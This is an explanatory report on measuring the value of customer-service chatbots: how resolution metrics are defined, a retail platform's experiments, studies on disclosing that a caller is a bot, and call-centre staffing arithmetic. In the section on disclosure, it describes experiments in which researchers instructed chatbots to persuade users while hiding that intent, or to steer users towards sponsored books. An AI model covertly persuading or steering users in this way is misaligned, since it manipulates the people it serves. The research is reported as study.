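# The business case for customer-service chatbots: what has been measured on availability, scale, cost and jobs

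## What companies claim for chatbots and how the claims are measured

A customer-service chatbot is a program that talks with a company's customers, in writing or by voice, about orders, payments, deliveries and faults. For years, companies used chatbots mainly to sort questions before a human took over. Many now use chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These write their own replies, and some can also issue refunds.

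The business case rests on four claims: chatbots answer at any hour, handle any number of customers, cost less than staff, and win business from rivals. Anthropic, whose Claude models run the support software Fin, makes several of these claims in advertising what Fin has done for its maker, Intercom. It promises response times cut "from 30 minutes to seconds" and replies in over 45 languages, and it quotes an Intercom executive on how expensive customer support is to deliver. Whether a figure such as the response time supports the business case depends on what kind of software produced it, what the company counted, and what it compared the count with.

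### Scripted chatbots, AI assistants and autonomous agents

The designers of a scripted chatbot write the conversation in advance, deciding, for example, what text it shows and what question it asks next if a customer picks "returns". *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company T-Tech used for questions about its referral programme. It handled 29 kinds of request, which its designers had sorted into 20 scenarios.

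An AI assistant suggests replies to a worker, meaning a human employee or contractor, who decides what to send the customer. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied such a tool at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. A box beside the chat showed the worker a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The worker could send the text with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

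An autonomous agent talks to the customer directly and can carry out actions. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, distinguish agents from older designs by who controls the order of the steps. In what they call a workflow, the developer sets the order in advance. In an agent, the language model picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it finishes, fails or needs to ask the customer something. The agent they built at the bank Nubank has a tool that orders a replacement card.

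Mistakes are more serious when software can change service records. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) points out that an error can then be a wrong refund, cancellation or booking change, rather than just a wrong answer. Some products fall between answering questions and taking action. The system that T-Tech built to replace its scripted chatbot, for example, runs whole conversations on its own but can only look up records.

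Scripted chatbots and autonomous agents hand some conversations over to a worker, called an escalation, because the software cannot continue or the customer asks for a person. An AI assistant has no escalations because a worker is involved throughout. It can shorten the worker's part in a conversation, whereas an autonomous agent can remove the worker from it, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

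### The four claims in testable form

Availability is the share of queries answered at each hour of the day, and how quickly they are answered. Call centres already track one failure of availability, the abandonment rate. AWS's *Metrics definitions* for its call-centre software defines this as the share of contacts that customers end while waiting in the queue. Software with no queue has an abandonment rate of zero by design. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of a service desk, assumes that the chatbot admits every customer immediately. But customers the chatbot fails to help still have to go on to a human expert. If none is on shift overnight, they may wait hours for an answer even though the chatbot replied instantly.

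Scalability means that a company can handle extra volume without a proportionate increase in staff. A company can test this by tracking worker hours when volume jumps, for instance in a sales season. In the same model, the chatbot's time costs almost nothing. The expense is in development, and it rises increasingly steeply with the share of requests the chatbot can solve. If real systems behave this way, serving ten times as many customers adds little cost, but raising the share of requests solved from 60% to 80% is expensive.

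The cost claim is about cost per solved problem, which is all spending on a service channel divided by the number of problems it solves. Cost per conversation is easier to quote but much less useful, because a chat can be cheap and still leave the problem unsolved, so that the customer has to phone the next day.

Competitiveness means winning more sales or customers than rivals. It is probably the hardest of the four to test, because the evidence has to come from sales records, and sales change for many reasons besides the chatbot. A lead may also disappear once rivals buy the same product.

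### What counts as solved

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved. Companies like it because they can calculate it directly from their logs. Lazzaro (2026), in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, objects that it measures whether customers stay in the automated conversation, not whether they got help. The article appeared on the site of Ada, which sells support software and promotes its own measure, but the objection is sound. Stoianov and colleagues raise much the same objection to their own main measure, which they call automation, so they track returning customers separately.

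The resolution rate is the share of conversations in which the problem was solved, but it depends on who decides that. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a conversation as resolved when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped or leaves without asking for more. A conversation therefore counts as resolved even if a frustrated customer gives up and closes the window, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. Intercom stops counting the conversation as resolved if the customer returns to it, but the rule does not mention customers who phone instead. Zendesk, a competitor, has counted a chatbot conversation as resolved after 72 hours without activity if an AI model also classified the reply as relevant.

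Related measures are also common. Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines first-contact resolution as the company fully solving the issue with no callback, transfer or follow-up. Nubank's self-service rate is the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without escalation.

Repeat contact, which is measured without asking customers for their opinions, means the same customer coming back with the same issue within a set period. Alibaba, whose researchers call it a retrial, uses it to judge whether a chat resolved the issue. Ni and colleagues count returns within three days, while *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment at Taobao, uses a seven-day window. T-Tech reports returns within 24 hours, 48 hours and five days. A longer window catches more returns, so rates from different companies are comparable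 only if the windows match. Repeat contact also misses customers who give up and shop elsewhere.

An invented day shows how far these measures can drift apart. Suppose 100 customers write to a company's chatbot on a Tuesday.

| What happened | Conversations | Contained | Resolved by the seller's rule | Lasting resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software passed the customer to a worker | 30 | no | no | no |
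| The customer left before getting an answer | 10 | yes | no | no |
| The software answered, and the customer came back within three days | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| The software answered, and the customer did not come back | 45 | yes | yes | yes |
| Total counted | 100 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

The company can truthfully report 70% containment, a 60% resolution rate or 45% lasting resolution for the same day's chats. Even the 45% figure may include a few people who gave up. It also means little without the same count for human workers, because some of their customers contact the company again too.

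Companies do switch between such definitions. Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate counted only "verified" resolutions, those with additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The new rate, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), also includes "contained" ones, which the software handled without human involvement or follow-up. If Zendesk's check had verified 45 of the 60 answered conversations above, the dashboard would have shown 45% under the old formula and 60% under the new one. Zendesk warned clients that they might see an increase and recalculated up to two years of past data to match. It still bills only for verified resolutions. Someone comparing an old screenshot with a new one could mistake the change in formula for an improvement in performance.

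In March 2026, Intercom began to count some conversations that Fin hands to a human as billable successes, if the client had set Fin up to hand them over (Intercom, *From resolutions to outcomes*, 2026). It did not change how it defines the resolution rate, so the number of successes on a client's bill can now exceed the number of resolutions.

Claims about time should also distinguish handling time from chat duration. Handling time is the time a human worker spends working on one query, while chat duration is how long the conversation lasts. The two differ because workers handle several customers at once. In the data of Wang and colleagues, a worker had about three chats open at a time. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, and the worker was active in it for 248 of them. A shorter chat is pleasant for the customer, but the wage bill depends on handling time. T-Tech's measure is closer to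 handling time because it averages the time workers spend on each customer's conversations.

Customer ratings come only from customers who choose to answer. On Taobao, customers score a chat from one to five, and in both experiments they rated only about one chat in six or seven. Nubank uses a "transactional" variant of the net promoter score. Right after a support conversation, it asks customers how likely they are to recommend the company, then subtracts the share of detractors from the share of promoters.

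### Compared with what

The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. The UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex*, part of its handbook on evaluating policy, describes the counterfactual as a group or period that the intervention did not affect, which stands in for what would otherwise have happened. In a chatbot study, the comparison condition is whatever customers or workers without the new tool received. T-Tech compared its new system with its own scripted chatbot, so its results measure an improvement on that chatbot. The results could be quite different if the comparison were with experienced workers or with a phone that goes unanswered at night.

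Companies usually send the easy queries to the software, which makes its performance look better than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 queries are easy and 30 are hard, and workers solve 63 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones, or 78 in all. The company then gives the easy queries to an autonomous agent, which solves 56 of them. The company can now report that the software solves 80% of its conversations, compared with 50% for workers and 78% overall before the change. But workers used to solve 90% of those easy queries, and the total solved has fallen from 78 to 71. The workers' average handling time will also have risen, even though nobody is working more slowly, because they now handle only hard queries.

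A fair comparison matches the software's chats with similar chats handled by workers. At Taobao in August 2024, the autonomous agent took only standardised issues, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. Alibaba labelled every worker's chats as suitable or unsuitable for the software, including those of workers who did not have it. This let Wang and colleagues compare the software's chats with the same kind of chats handled by workers. Escalation can also distort comparisons, because a company can raise its software's satisfaction score by passing hard cases and angry customers to workers, a trade-off that Gupta and colleagues acknowledge at Nubank.

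### How much weight a figure can bear

A randomised experiment gives the strongest evidence that a tool caused a change. Chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups should not differ in any other way that matters. Alibaba randomised among workers and T-Tech among customers. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews research on local economic policy, grades studies from 1 to 5 on *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)* and gives randomised trials a 5.

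Companies often introduce the tool team by team rather than assigning it at random. A difference-in-differences comparison then uses the teams still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the tool. If chats in the teams with the tool fall from 10 minutes to 8, and chats in the other teams fall from 11 to 10 over the same weeks, the estimated effect is a reduction of one minute, the difference between the two falls. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which may well be untrue if the company started with its keenest team. The *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (2016) lists the method at level 3. The two Taobao experiments combine it with random assignment, which makes the assumption of equal change much safer.

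Most company announcements compare a figure, such as response time, before and after the company installed the software. Without an untreated group, the change also includes the effects of everything else that happened in between, such as a quieter season, a new returns policy or a hiring freeze. The guide puts these comparisons at level 2 or below.

Surveys and forecasts are not on the scale, and they are weaker evidence of cause than anything on it. A survey of executives can show how many have bought the software or believe that it helps, but not what would have happened without it. Sellers quote forecasts as if they were observations. Microsoft, which sells contact-centre software, begins its article on measurement with a prediction by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will resolve 80% of common service issues on their own by 2029.

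The ranking reflects how well each design shows cause and effect, but a study with a strong design can still be too short to measure some effects. The T-Tech test ran for eight days, and the Taobao experiments ran for 17 days and four weeks. Those periods are long enough to show a change in chats but too short to show much change in hiring. The only evidence available on jobs may be weaker but cover a longer period.

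Experiments with AI assistants can measure two different effects, because workers who get the tool need not use it. Suppose a company gives an assistant to half its workers at random, and they use its suggestions in a quarter of their chats. Their chats are, on average, 5 seconds shorter than those of the other workers. This is the effect of being given the tool, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. If the whole saving came from the quarter of chats where workers used a suggestion, those chats became 20 seconds shorter on average. This is the effect of using the tool, called the local average treatment effect. "Local" means that the estimate applies to workers who used the tool more because they got access, and may not apply to colleagues who would have to be pushed to use it.

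Comparing chats with a suggestion against chats without one would be simpler, but workers choose when to use the tool, so the comparison could confuse the tool's effect with differences between workers. Ni and colleagues give the example that workers with high ratings may use it less. Dividing the access effect by the rate of use avoids this problem, as long as the tool changes nothing in chats where it isn't used. Researchers can check that by looking at workers who had access but never used the tool, since their chats should look like those of workers without access. For a company deciding whether to buy the tool, the 5-second access effect is the better guide, because it already allows for workers who won't use it.

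## A shopping chatbot where nobody answered before: availability, sales and competition

A shopper who asks an online store about a size or a delivery date and gets no answer may buy elsewhere, or not at all. The best evidence of what an answer is worth comes from a large retail platform that sells to more than 100 countries and regions. Between September 2023 and June 2024, it added generative AI to seven parts of its business and tested each addition in a randomised experiment. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed sales data, which were available for five of the seven. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase.

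### What the chatbot changed

The platform sells some products itself but has too few workers to answer every question about them, so those workers only help people who have already bought something. Shoppers who ask a question before buying normally get an automatic notice that no service is available. In September and October 2023, the platform gave a random two-thirds of these shoppers a chatbot instead. The chatbot answered questions about features, prices, stock and delivery at any hour and in many languages. The comparison covers 44,614 consumers, of whom 29,157 got the chatbot and 15,457 got the usual notice.

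Consumers with the chatbot spent 27 cents more on average, a rise of 16.3% from about $1.69. The averages are low because most people who asked a question bought nothing. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 28%, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. A gain is therefore very likely, but it could be much smaller or larger than 16%.

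The chatbot mainly increased the number of buyers. The share of consumers who bought anything during the experiment (the conversion rate) rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, a relative increase of 21.7%, with an interval of 14% to 30%. That is 13 more buyers for every 1,000 people who asked a question.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the value of the average basket fell by 4.5%, but describe it as unchanged. The fall could easily be chance, but only 3,076 people bought anything, and the interval runs from a 12% fall to a 3% rise. A small fall would not be surprising, since shoppers who bought only because they got an answer may have been looking at cheaper items than those who would have bought anyway.

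A chatbot that oversells products or invents features could raise sales at first and returns later, so Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year after each purchase. The chatbot group's return rate was 2.1% higher in relative terms, with an interval from 9% lower to 13% higher, so the data rule out a large increase but not a moderate one. Only 1,008 buyers left a rating, and the share of four- and five-star ratings was 4.5% higher in the chatbot group, with an interval from just below zero to 9%. The platform withheld the chat transcripts for confidentiality, so the researchers could not check whether the chatbot's answers were true.

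### Answering at all compared with replacing a worker

The shoppers in the comparison group got no help, so the 16.3% gain comes from answering questions rather than leaving them unanswered. A company that already answers these questions should not expect the same gain from switching to software, because it already gets most of that benefit from its current service.

Two further groups in the same study show this. In one, workers answered all the questions, while in the other, the chatbot answered first and escalated whatever it could not resolve. The approximate figures below are calculated from the differences Fang and colleagues estimated between the groups.

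| Who answered | Consumers | Buyers per 1,000 | Average spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 15,457 | 60 | $1.69 |
| Workers only | 15,579 | 74 | $1.89 |
| Chatbot only | 29,157 | 73 | $1.96 |
| Chatbot first, then workers | 14,888 | 78 | $2.11 |

Workers brought in about 14 more buyers per 1,000 than the notice did, and the chatbot brought in 13 more, so whether a worker or the chatbot answered made little difference on this measure.

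Fang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matches human service, which is a little stronger than their data support. Sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot alone than with workers alone, but the interval runs from 6% lower to 14% higher. Alibaba and Nubank have run better tests of replacement, in which software took over chats that workers used to handle.

Sales were highest with the chatbot and workers combined, at 11.5% above those with workers alone, though the interval for that difference just includes zero. Fang and colleagues use the 11.5% as a cautious lower estimate of the chatbot's value, because the notice might have annoyed shoppers and so inflated the 16.3%. Their worry is reasonable, but the 11.5% measures a different effect, that of adding a chatbot to a desk that already has staff. Including a group of shoppers who saw neither a chat button nor a notice would have shown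 whether the notice itself drove people away.

Many companies have workers to answer questions during the day and nobody at night. The experiment did not test that arrangement, since the comparison group got the notice at all hours. If a quarter of a store's questions arrived when it was closed, and the full 16.3% increase applied to those shoppers, sales to everyone who asks a question would rise by only about 4%. The gain would probably be smaller, because some people who write at midnight would still buy after a reply the next morning.

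The effect on a store's total sales also depends on how many shoppers use the chatbot. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, a 2026 study of another deployment, found that 6.1% of users had adopted a platform's AI assistant by July 2025. If 6% of a store's customers used a chatbot and spent 16% more as a result, total sales would rise by about 1%, assuming they would otherwise spend as much as everyone else.

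The adopters in that study were already keen customers who spent more than twice as much time logged in as other users. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the chatbot's estimated gains were larger among people who had bought little before, although the evidence for that difference is weak. A shopping assistant may therefore attract many of the customers whose purchases it changes least.

### The other six experiments and the $5 estimate

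The platform's other experiments also suggest that gains depend on what was there before. The table shows the five experiments with detailed sales data, including the chatbot experiment. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Use of generative AI | Comparison condition | Change in sales | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot before purchase | Notice that no service was available | +16.3% | +5.0% to +27.5% |
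| Search | Basic translation of the shopper's query | +2.9% | +0.1% to +5.7% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, where there was any | +2.1% | +0.4% to +3.7% |
| Marketing messages to phones | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6% | −4.8% to +8.0% |
| Titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | −12.5% to +3.4% |

The product descriptions are the clearest parallel to the chatbot, because in both cases the AI text helped where shoppers had previously had little information. In the English-language part of that experiment, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description was missing or had fewer than 50 words. For products with longer descriptions, the change was close to zero.

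Neither advertising experiment had a detectable effect on sales. The new Google titles got 10% fewer clicks, perhaps because the model dropped popular phrases such as "New Arrival". For the remaining two experiments, the platform supplied only its own results, without a measure of uncertainty. It reported a 15% higher success rate in disputes over reversed card payments, and 5.2% higher customer satisfaction when workers in the Philippines had live translation.

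Fang and colleagues combine four of these effects into an estimate of about $5 in extra sales per consumer per year. They multiply each effect by the number of times they expect it to recur in a year and add up the results:

- The chatbot experiment lasted two months, so they multiply its 27.4 cents by six and get $1.64.
- Search adds $2.63, from 6.48 cents in each nine-day experiment.
- Product descriptions add 54 cents, from about one cent a week.
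- Marketing messages add 37 cents, from a tenth of a cent a day.

The total is $5.18. A lower estimate, $4.63, uses the comparison between workers alone and workers with the chatbot. It also uses a smaller figure for marketing messages, one that isn't adjusted for the fact that only about 40% of the treatment group received AI-written messages.

The chatbot's part of this sum is probably too high. The 27.4 cents is an average among people who asked a question, and multiplying it by six assumes a typical consumer asks one every two months. If that consumer asked once a year, the chatbot would add 27 cents instead of $1.64, and the total would fall to about $3.80. The sum includes the marketing messages, whose effect on sales might be zero, and leaves out the Google titles, whose estimated effect was negative. It also assumes that the four gains last all year and do not overlap.

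The extra sales were also not all profit. If the platform kept 20 cents of every extra dollar after paying for the goods (an invented but plausible margin), the chatbot would have earned it about five cents per person who asked a question, before the software's running costs. Fang and colleagues did not observe the costs of computing, engineering or reorganisation, so they could not calculate a return on the investment. They point out that the platform went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025, which suggests that its managers found them worth paying for. But managers can also expand a technology because they expect it to become profitable later, or because their rivals have it.

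Two months is too short to show whether shoppers stayed loyal, or whether some of them bought in September what they would have bought in December. The study also covers only one company, which chose the uses to test. Fang and Yuan were consultants for the platform during the project, and a third author, Zhang, was its employee. The other two authors declared no conflict of interest. Random assignment protects the comparison within each experiment, but it cannot show whether a team with less at stake would have chosen the same seven uses. The authors did publish the failure of the Google titles, which counts in their favour.

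### Telling customers that they are talking to software

Shoppers on the platform opened the chat themselves, whereas a company that uses a chatbot to find customers has to contact people who didn't ask to hear from it. An older experiment suggested that telling those people the caller is a chatbot could lose the sale.

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to sales calls from either a voice chatbot or a human worker. The people were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. A chatbot that did not disclose it was a machine sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew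 they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended the call sooner, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The fall was smaller if the chatbot disclosed this later in the call or if the customer had used AI before.

Newer tests have found much smaller effects, although none repeats the 2019 experiment exactly. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied automated calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the chatbot said at the beginning that it was a chatbot. Adding filler words and interjections to its speech made drivers 5.6% more likely to respond, and these features still helped when the chatbot disclosed what it was. The 11% drop is in responses to offers of work, not purchases, so it measures something different from the 79.7%.

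In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure with a recent language model (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy. Without a label, the bot moved opinions by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying the text came from AI, it moved them by 13.1 points, practically the same. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, realised they were talking to a chatbot. Many more people would have been surprised to learn this during a phone call in 2019.

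A third group in that experiment saw the label and the bot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and hide that it was doing so. The effect fell by half, to 6.3 points. People therefore reacted more to the bot's purpose than to the fact that it was a machine. A shopping chatbot's purpose is more obvious than a political one's, so disclosing that it is meant to sell something might reduce its effect less.

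*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 experiment, supports the same conclusion. Its 2,012 participants chose a book with the help of a chatbot or ordinary search. When the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. In another version, the researchers labelled the sponsored books and warned people that the chatbot would promote some products. The chatbot still sold substantially more sponsored books than a system that displayed them without recommending them. Such sales may benefit the seller, but they are weaker evidence that the chatbot helped the customer.

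Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. *When sales agents aren't human*, a 2025 policy brief from Universidade Católica Portuguesa, advises companies to disclose the bot before the conversation begins and to give it a warm style, with humour, emojis and personalised replies. It reports that this preserves trust and purchase intentions, but people who say they would buy do not always do so. None of these newer tests measured purchases by shoppers who had opened a support chat themselves. Those shoppers probably have less reason to object to software when the alternative is no answer at all.

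### Whether a lead over rivals lasts

The experiment compared the platform's customers with each other while its rivals carried on as before. It can show that answering customers' questions leads to more purchases, but not how many of the extra purchases would otherwise have gone to another store. That number matters for the claim that chatbots make a company more competitive.

Suppose two rival stores each have 60 buyers a day, and the first installs a chatbot. It gains 13 buyers, eight who would have bought from the second store and five who would have bought nothing. The first store now has 73 buyers and the second has 52. Then the second store installs the same chatbot, wins back its eight buyers and gains five new ones. Both stores end up with 65 buyers, so the first store's lasting gain is five instead of 13, and both are paying for the software. If they also cut prices to compete for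 the new buyers, more of the benefit goes to customers.

The split between new purchases and purchases taken from rivals is unknown. Fang and colleagues looked for shifts within the platform. In the search experiment, for example, they found no significant change in purchases made outside search, but that check does not cover purchases at other stores. They acknowledge that rivals could respond with different prices or advertising, which might shrink or enlarge the gain.

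A lead can last longer if rivals cannot easily copy it, for instance because the chatbot depends on good product data or on the company's ability to ship what it promises. A rival that installs the software badly may also never catch up. But many suppliers now sell chatbots, and having one is no longer unusual. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Chatbots were the most widely established of the AI tools in the survey, with 47% of respondents saying their organisations were scaling them across the business.

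Profits have not risen as widely. In the same survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also described its value as significant. These figures reflect what respondents believe and cover every use of AI, from writing software to managing supply chains, so they do not show how often customer-service chatbots raise profits. The chatbots in the survey also include tools for employees.

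The flat figure fits the idea that competition erodes the gains, but some organisations may instead have installed the tools badly or spent the savings on more AI. Tinkoff and colleagues also report that respondents often named competitive differentiation as a benefit, although two rivals can both believe that AI has put them ahead. Co-author Michael Chui observes that companies increasingly treat spending on general tools such as chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, much like office software. A company may need such a tool to keep up with its rivals and still gain no advantage over them.

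Survey respondents most often linked AI to higher revenue in marketing and sales. Service operations, which usually include customer support, were among the areas where they most often reported lower costs. For most companies that already answer their customers, the financial case for a chatbot therefore depends more on how much human work it saves than on new sales.

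## Staffing a call centre when a chatbot takes half the calls

A call centre whose chatbot solves half its calls still needs more than half its workers. The number depends on which calls the chatbot takes and how quickly the company wants to answer the rest. For example, a hypothetical call centre receives 300 calls an hour, each call takes a worker 6 minutes on average, and the company aims to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds.

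### From calls to workers

Call-centre planners start with the offered load, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the average handling time in hours. Here it is 300 × 0.1 = 30, so customers bring 30 hours of work every hour. Thirty workers would be enough if calls arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly 6 minutes. Real calls arrive in bunches and vary in length, so the company needs more than 30 workers to keep waits short.

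The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a caller has to wait. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, present it in a form equivalent to this one:

C = T ÷ (S + T)

- C is the probability that a caller has to wait.
- a is the offered load, and s is the number of workers, which must be larger than a.
- S is the sum of aᵏ ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to s − 1, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k (and 0! is 1). Each term is the relative likelihood that exactly k workers are busy, so S covers every situation in which someone is free to answer.
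- T is (aˢ ÷ s!) × s ÷ (s − a). It covers the situations in which everyone is busy.

A second formula turns C into the share of calls answered within t seconds, where h is the average handling time in seconds and e is about 2.718:

Share answered in time = 1 − C × e^(−(s − a) × t ÷ h)

With 36 workers, S is 22.32 times 30³⁶ ÷ 36!, and T is 6 times the same number, which cancels out to give C = 6 ÷ 28.32 = 0.212. The exponential term is e^(−6 × 20 ÷ 360) = 0.717. The product of the two, 0.152, is the share of callers who wait longer than 20 seconds, so the team answers 84.8% in time. With 35 workers, the team answers 78.4% in time, just below the target, so the call centre needs 36.

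Suppose a chatbot solves 150 of the 300 calls, and that these would have taken a worker 4.5 minutes on average. The other 150 must average 7.5 minutes, because all 300 averaged 6. The workers' load falls to 150 × 0.125 = 18.75, a drop of 37.5%. With 24 workers, C = 4.57 ÷ (20.87 + 4.57) = 0.180 and the exponential term is e^(−5.25 × 20 ÷ 450) = 0.792. About 14.2% of callers wait more than 20 seconds, so the team answers 85.8% in time.

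| Calls reaching workers | Workers | Callers who have to wait | Answered within 20 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 an hour, 6 minutes each | 35 | 28.5% | 78.4% |
| 300 an hour, 6 minutes each | 36 | 21.2% | 84.8% |
| 150 an hour, 7.5 minutes each | 23 | 26.1% | 78.4% |
| 150 an hour, 7.5 minutes each | 24 | 18.0% | 85.8% |

The chatbot halves the calls but reduces the workers needed by only a third, from 36 to 24. These are the people taking calls at a given moment, so the company would have to employ more to cover breaks, training and sickness. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random around a steady average, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that nobody hangs up. Some callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else.

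### Why the saving is less than half

The call centre needs 24 workers, six more than half of the original 36. The table shows each cause separately, and its last row adds customers whom the chatbot fails to help.

| Situation | Calls per hour | Average minutes | Offered load | Workers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 300 | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Chatbot takes half, and the rest are no harder | 150 | 6 | 15 | 19 |
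| Chatbot takes the easier half | 150 | 7.5 | 18.75 | 24 |
| As above, but a fifth of the chatbot's customers phone anyway | 180 | 7 | 21 | 26 |

Five of the six extra workers are needed because the remaining calls are harder. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, November 2026) reports a similar pattern described by managers in South Africa's outsourcing industry, where AI is taking over routine work and leaving workers with harder problems that take longer. This supports the example's premise that the remaining calls take longer, but the 7.5 minutes is an assumption. Each extra minute per remaining call requires about three more workers, so a buyer should estimate this figure from its own call records.

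The sixth worker is needed because the pool is smaller. When many workers share one queue, nobody sits idle while a caller waits for someone else. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues show that, for the same amount of work, sharing a queue can greatly reduce delays compared with giving each worker a separate one. They also explain the square-root rule, under which the number of spare workers should grow with the square root of the load. A load four times as large therefore needs only about twice as many spare workers.

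By the same rule, a company becomes less efficient when its load shrinks. In the example, spare capacity rises from 20% to 28% of the load, and workers spend 78% of their time on calls instead of 83%. The effect is larger at small desks. A desk that receives 30 six-minute calls an hour needs 6 workers to meet the same target. If a chatbot takes half the calls and the rest are no harder, the desk still needs 4.

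Failed chats reduce the saving further. If 30 of the chatbot's 150 customers phone anyway, and each of those calls takes 4.5 minutes, the company needs 26 workers. The calls could well take longer, because the customer may have to explain everything again. *Customer Service Operations* calls this a cold transfer. In a warm transfer, the first worker explains the problem to the next one before handing over the customer. Chatbots have typically been unable to do this. In the paper's survey, customers preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait.

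Wang and colleagues found that customers at Taobao, where workers handled the great majority of chats, made contact again within seven days after 43% of chats. To plan staffing, a call centre therefore needs to know how many more people call back after using the chatbot than would have after talking to a worker.

A company could also keep all 36 workers and give customers more time. With 150 calls an hour, each call could last 12 minutes on average and the team would still meet its target. *Customer Service Operations* presents a model in which adding a chatbot does not necessarily reduce staffing. It can instead make it worthwhile for workers to keep trying to solve a problem before they pass it to an expert. The model is theoretical, so it cannot show how often companies make that choice.

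### When volume triples for a day

Software has its clearest advantage when demand rises suddenly, because a company cannot hire and train dozens of people for one day. *Customer Service Operations* reports that managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support desks for universities, said in 2022 that a chatbot could handle a "virtually unlimited" number of inquiries. Suppliers such as Intercom now charge by the outcome, so a busy day costs more, but the software can still take the extra conversations immediately if the supplier has enough computing capacity.

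How much this helps depends on what the extra customers want. Suppose calls to the invented centre triple to 900 an hour. In one case, the mix of problems stays the same and the chatbot still solves half. In the other, a storm delays parcels, all 600 extra calls are simple 4.5-minute questions about delivery, and the chatbot solves 90% of them.

| Day | Workers needed without a chatbot | Workers needed with a chatbot |
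| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 36 | 24 |
| Triple volume, usual mix | 98 | 64 |
| Triple volume, extra calls all simple | 83 | 29 |

With the usual mix of problems, the company with a chatbot still needs 40 extra workers, because hard problems have tripled along with easy ones. If it cannot find them, the benefit goes almost entirely to the half of customers whose problems the chatbot can solve, and those who need a person are hardly better off than without it. The company's 24 workers can finish 192 calls an hour while 450 arrive. After an hour, a new caller would wait about 80 minutes, assuming nobody hangs up. At the same centre without a chatbot, 36 workers would finish 360 of 900 calls in that hour, and a new caller would then wait 90 minutes.

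In the storm, by contrast, the company without a chatbot needs 47 extra workers and the company with one needs only five. Even if the second company added nobody, its average wait would settle at about seven minutes. A retailer whose busy days bring mostly "where is my order?" calls therefore has a much stronger case for buying a chatbot than an insurer whose customers all ring with complicated claims after a flood.

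Some companies already use gig workers to absorb peaks. According to Wang and colleagues, Taobao handled up to a million chats a day during major promotions in 2024 and had about 38,000 service workers. They were independent gig workers whose pay depended on the number of chats they resolved. A platform that pays per chat spends little on idle time between peaks, since the workers bear most of that cost. Replacing spare capacity with software therefore saves it less than it would save a company that pays by the hour.

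### Easier service can create more demand

Research on earlier forms of self-service suggests that offering a chatbot changes how many questions customers have, although the calculations so far assume the number stays the same.

Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, studied a large American health insurer whose website gave customers information about policies, claims and coverage. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, they estimated that using the website increased phone calls by 14%. The insurer had expected the website to replace calls, but customers who could see more of their records found more to ask about. Calls fell by 29% for information that was unambiguous and easy to find, but rose substantially for ambiguous information.

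Online banking had a similar effect. *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels* (Campbell and Frei, 2009) followed customers of a large American bank between December 2004 and May 2007. It matched 40,027 people who began using online banking with the same number who had enrolled but never used it. Among the more active users, total transactions rose by about 28% relative to the matched group. Use of the automated phone line fell by more than half, but branch transactions rose by about 9% and calls to the call centre by about 4%.

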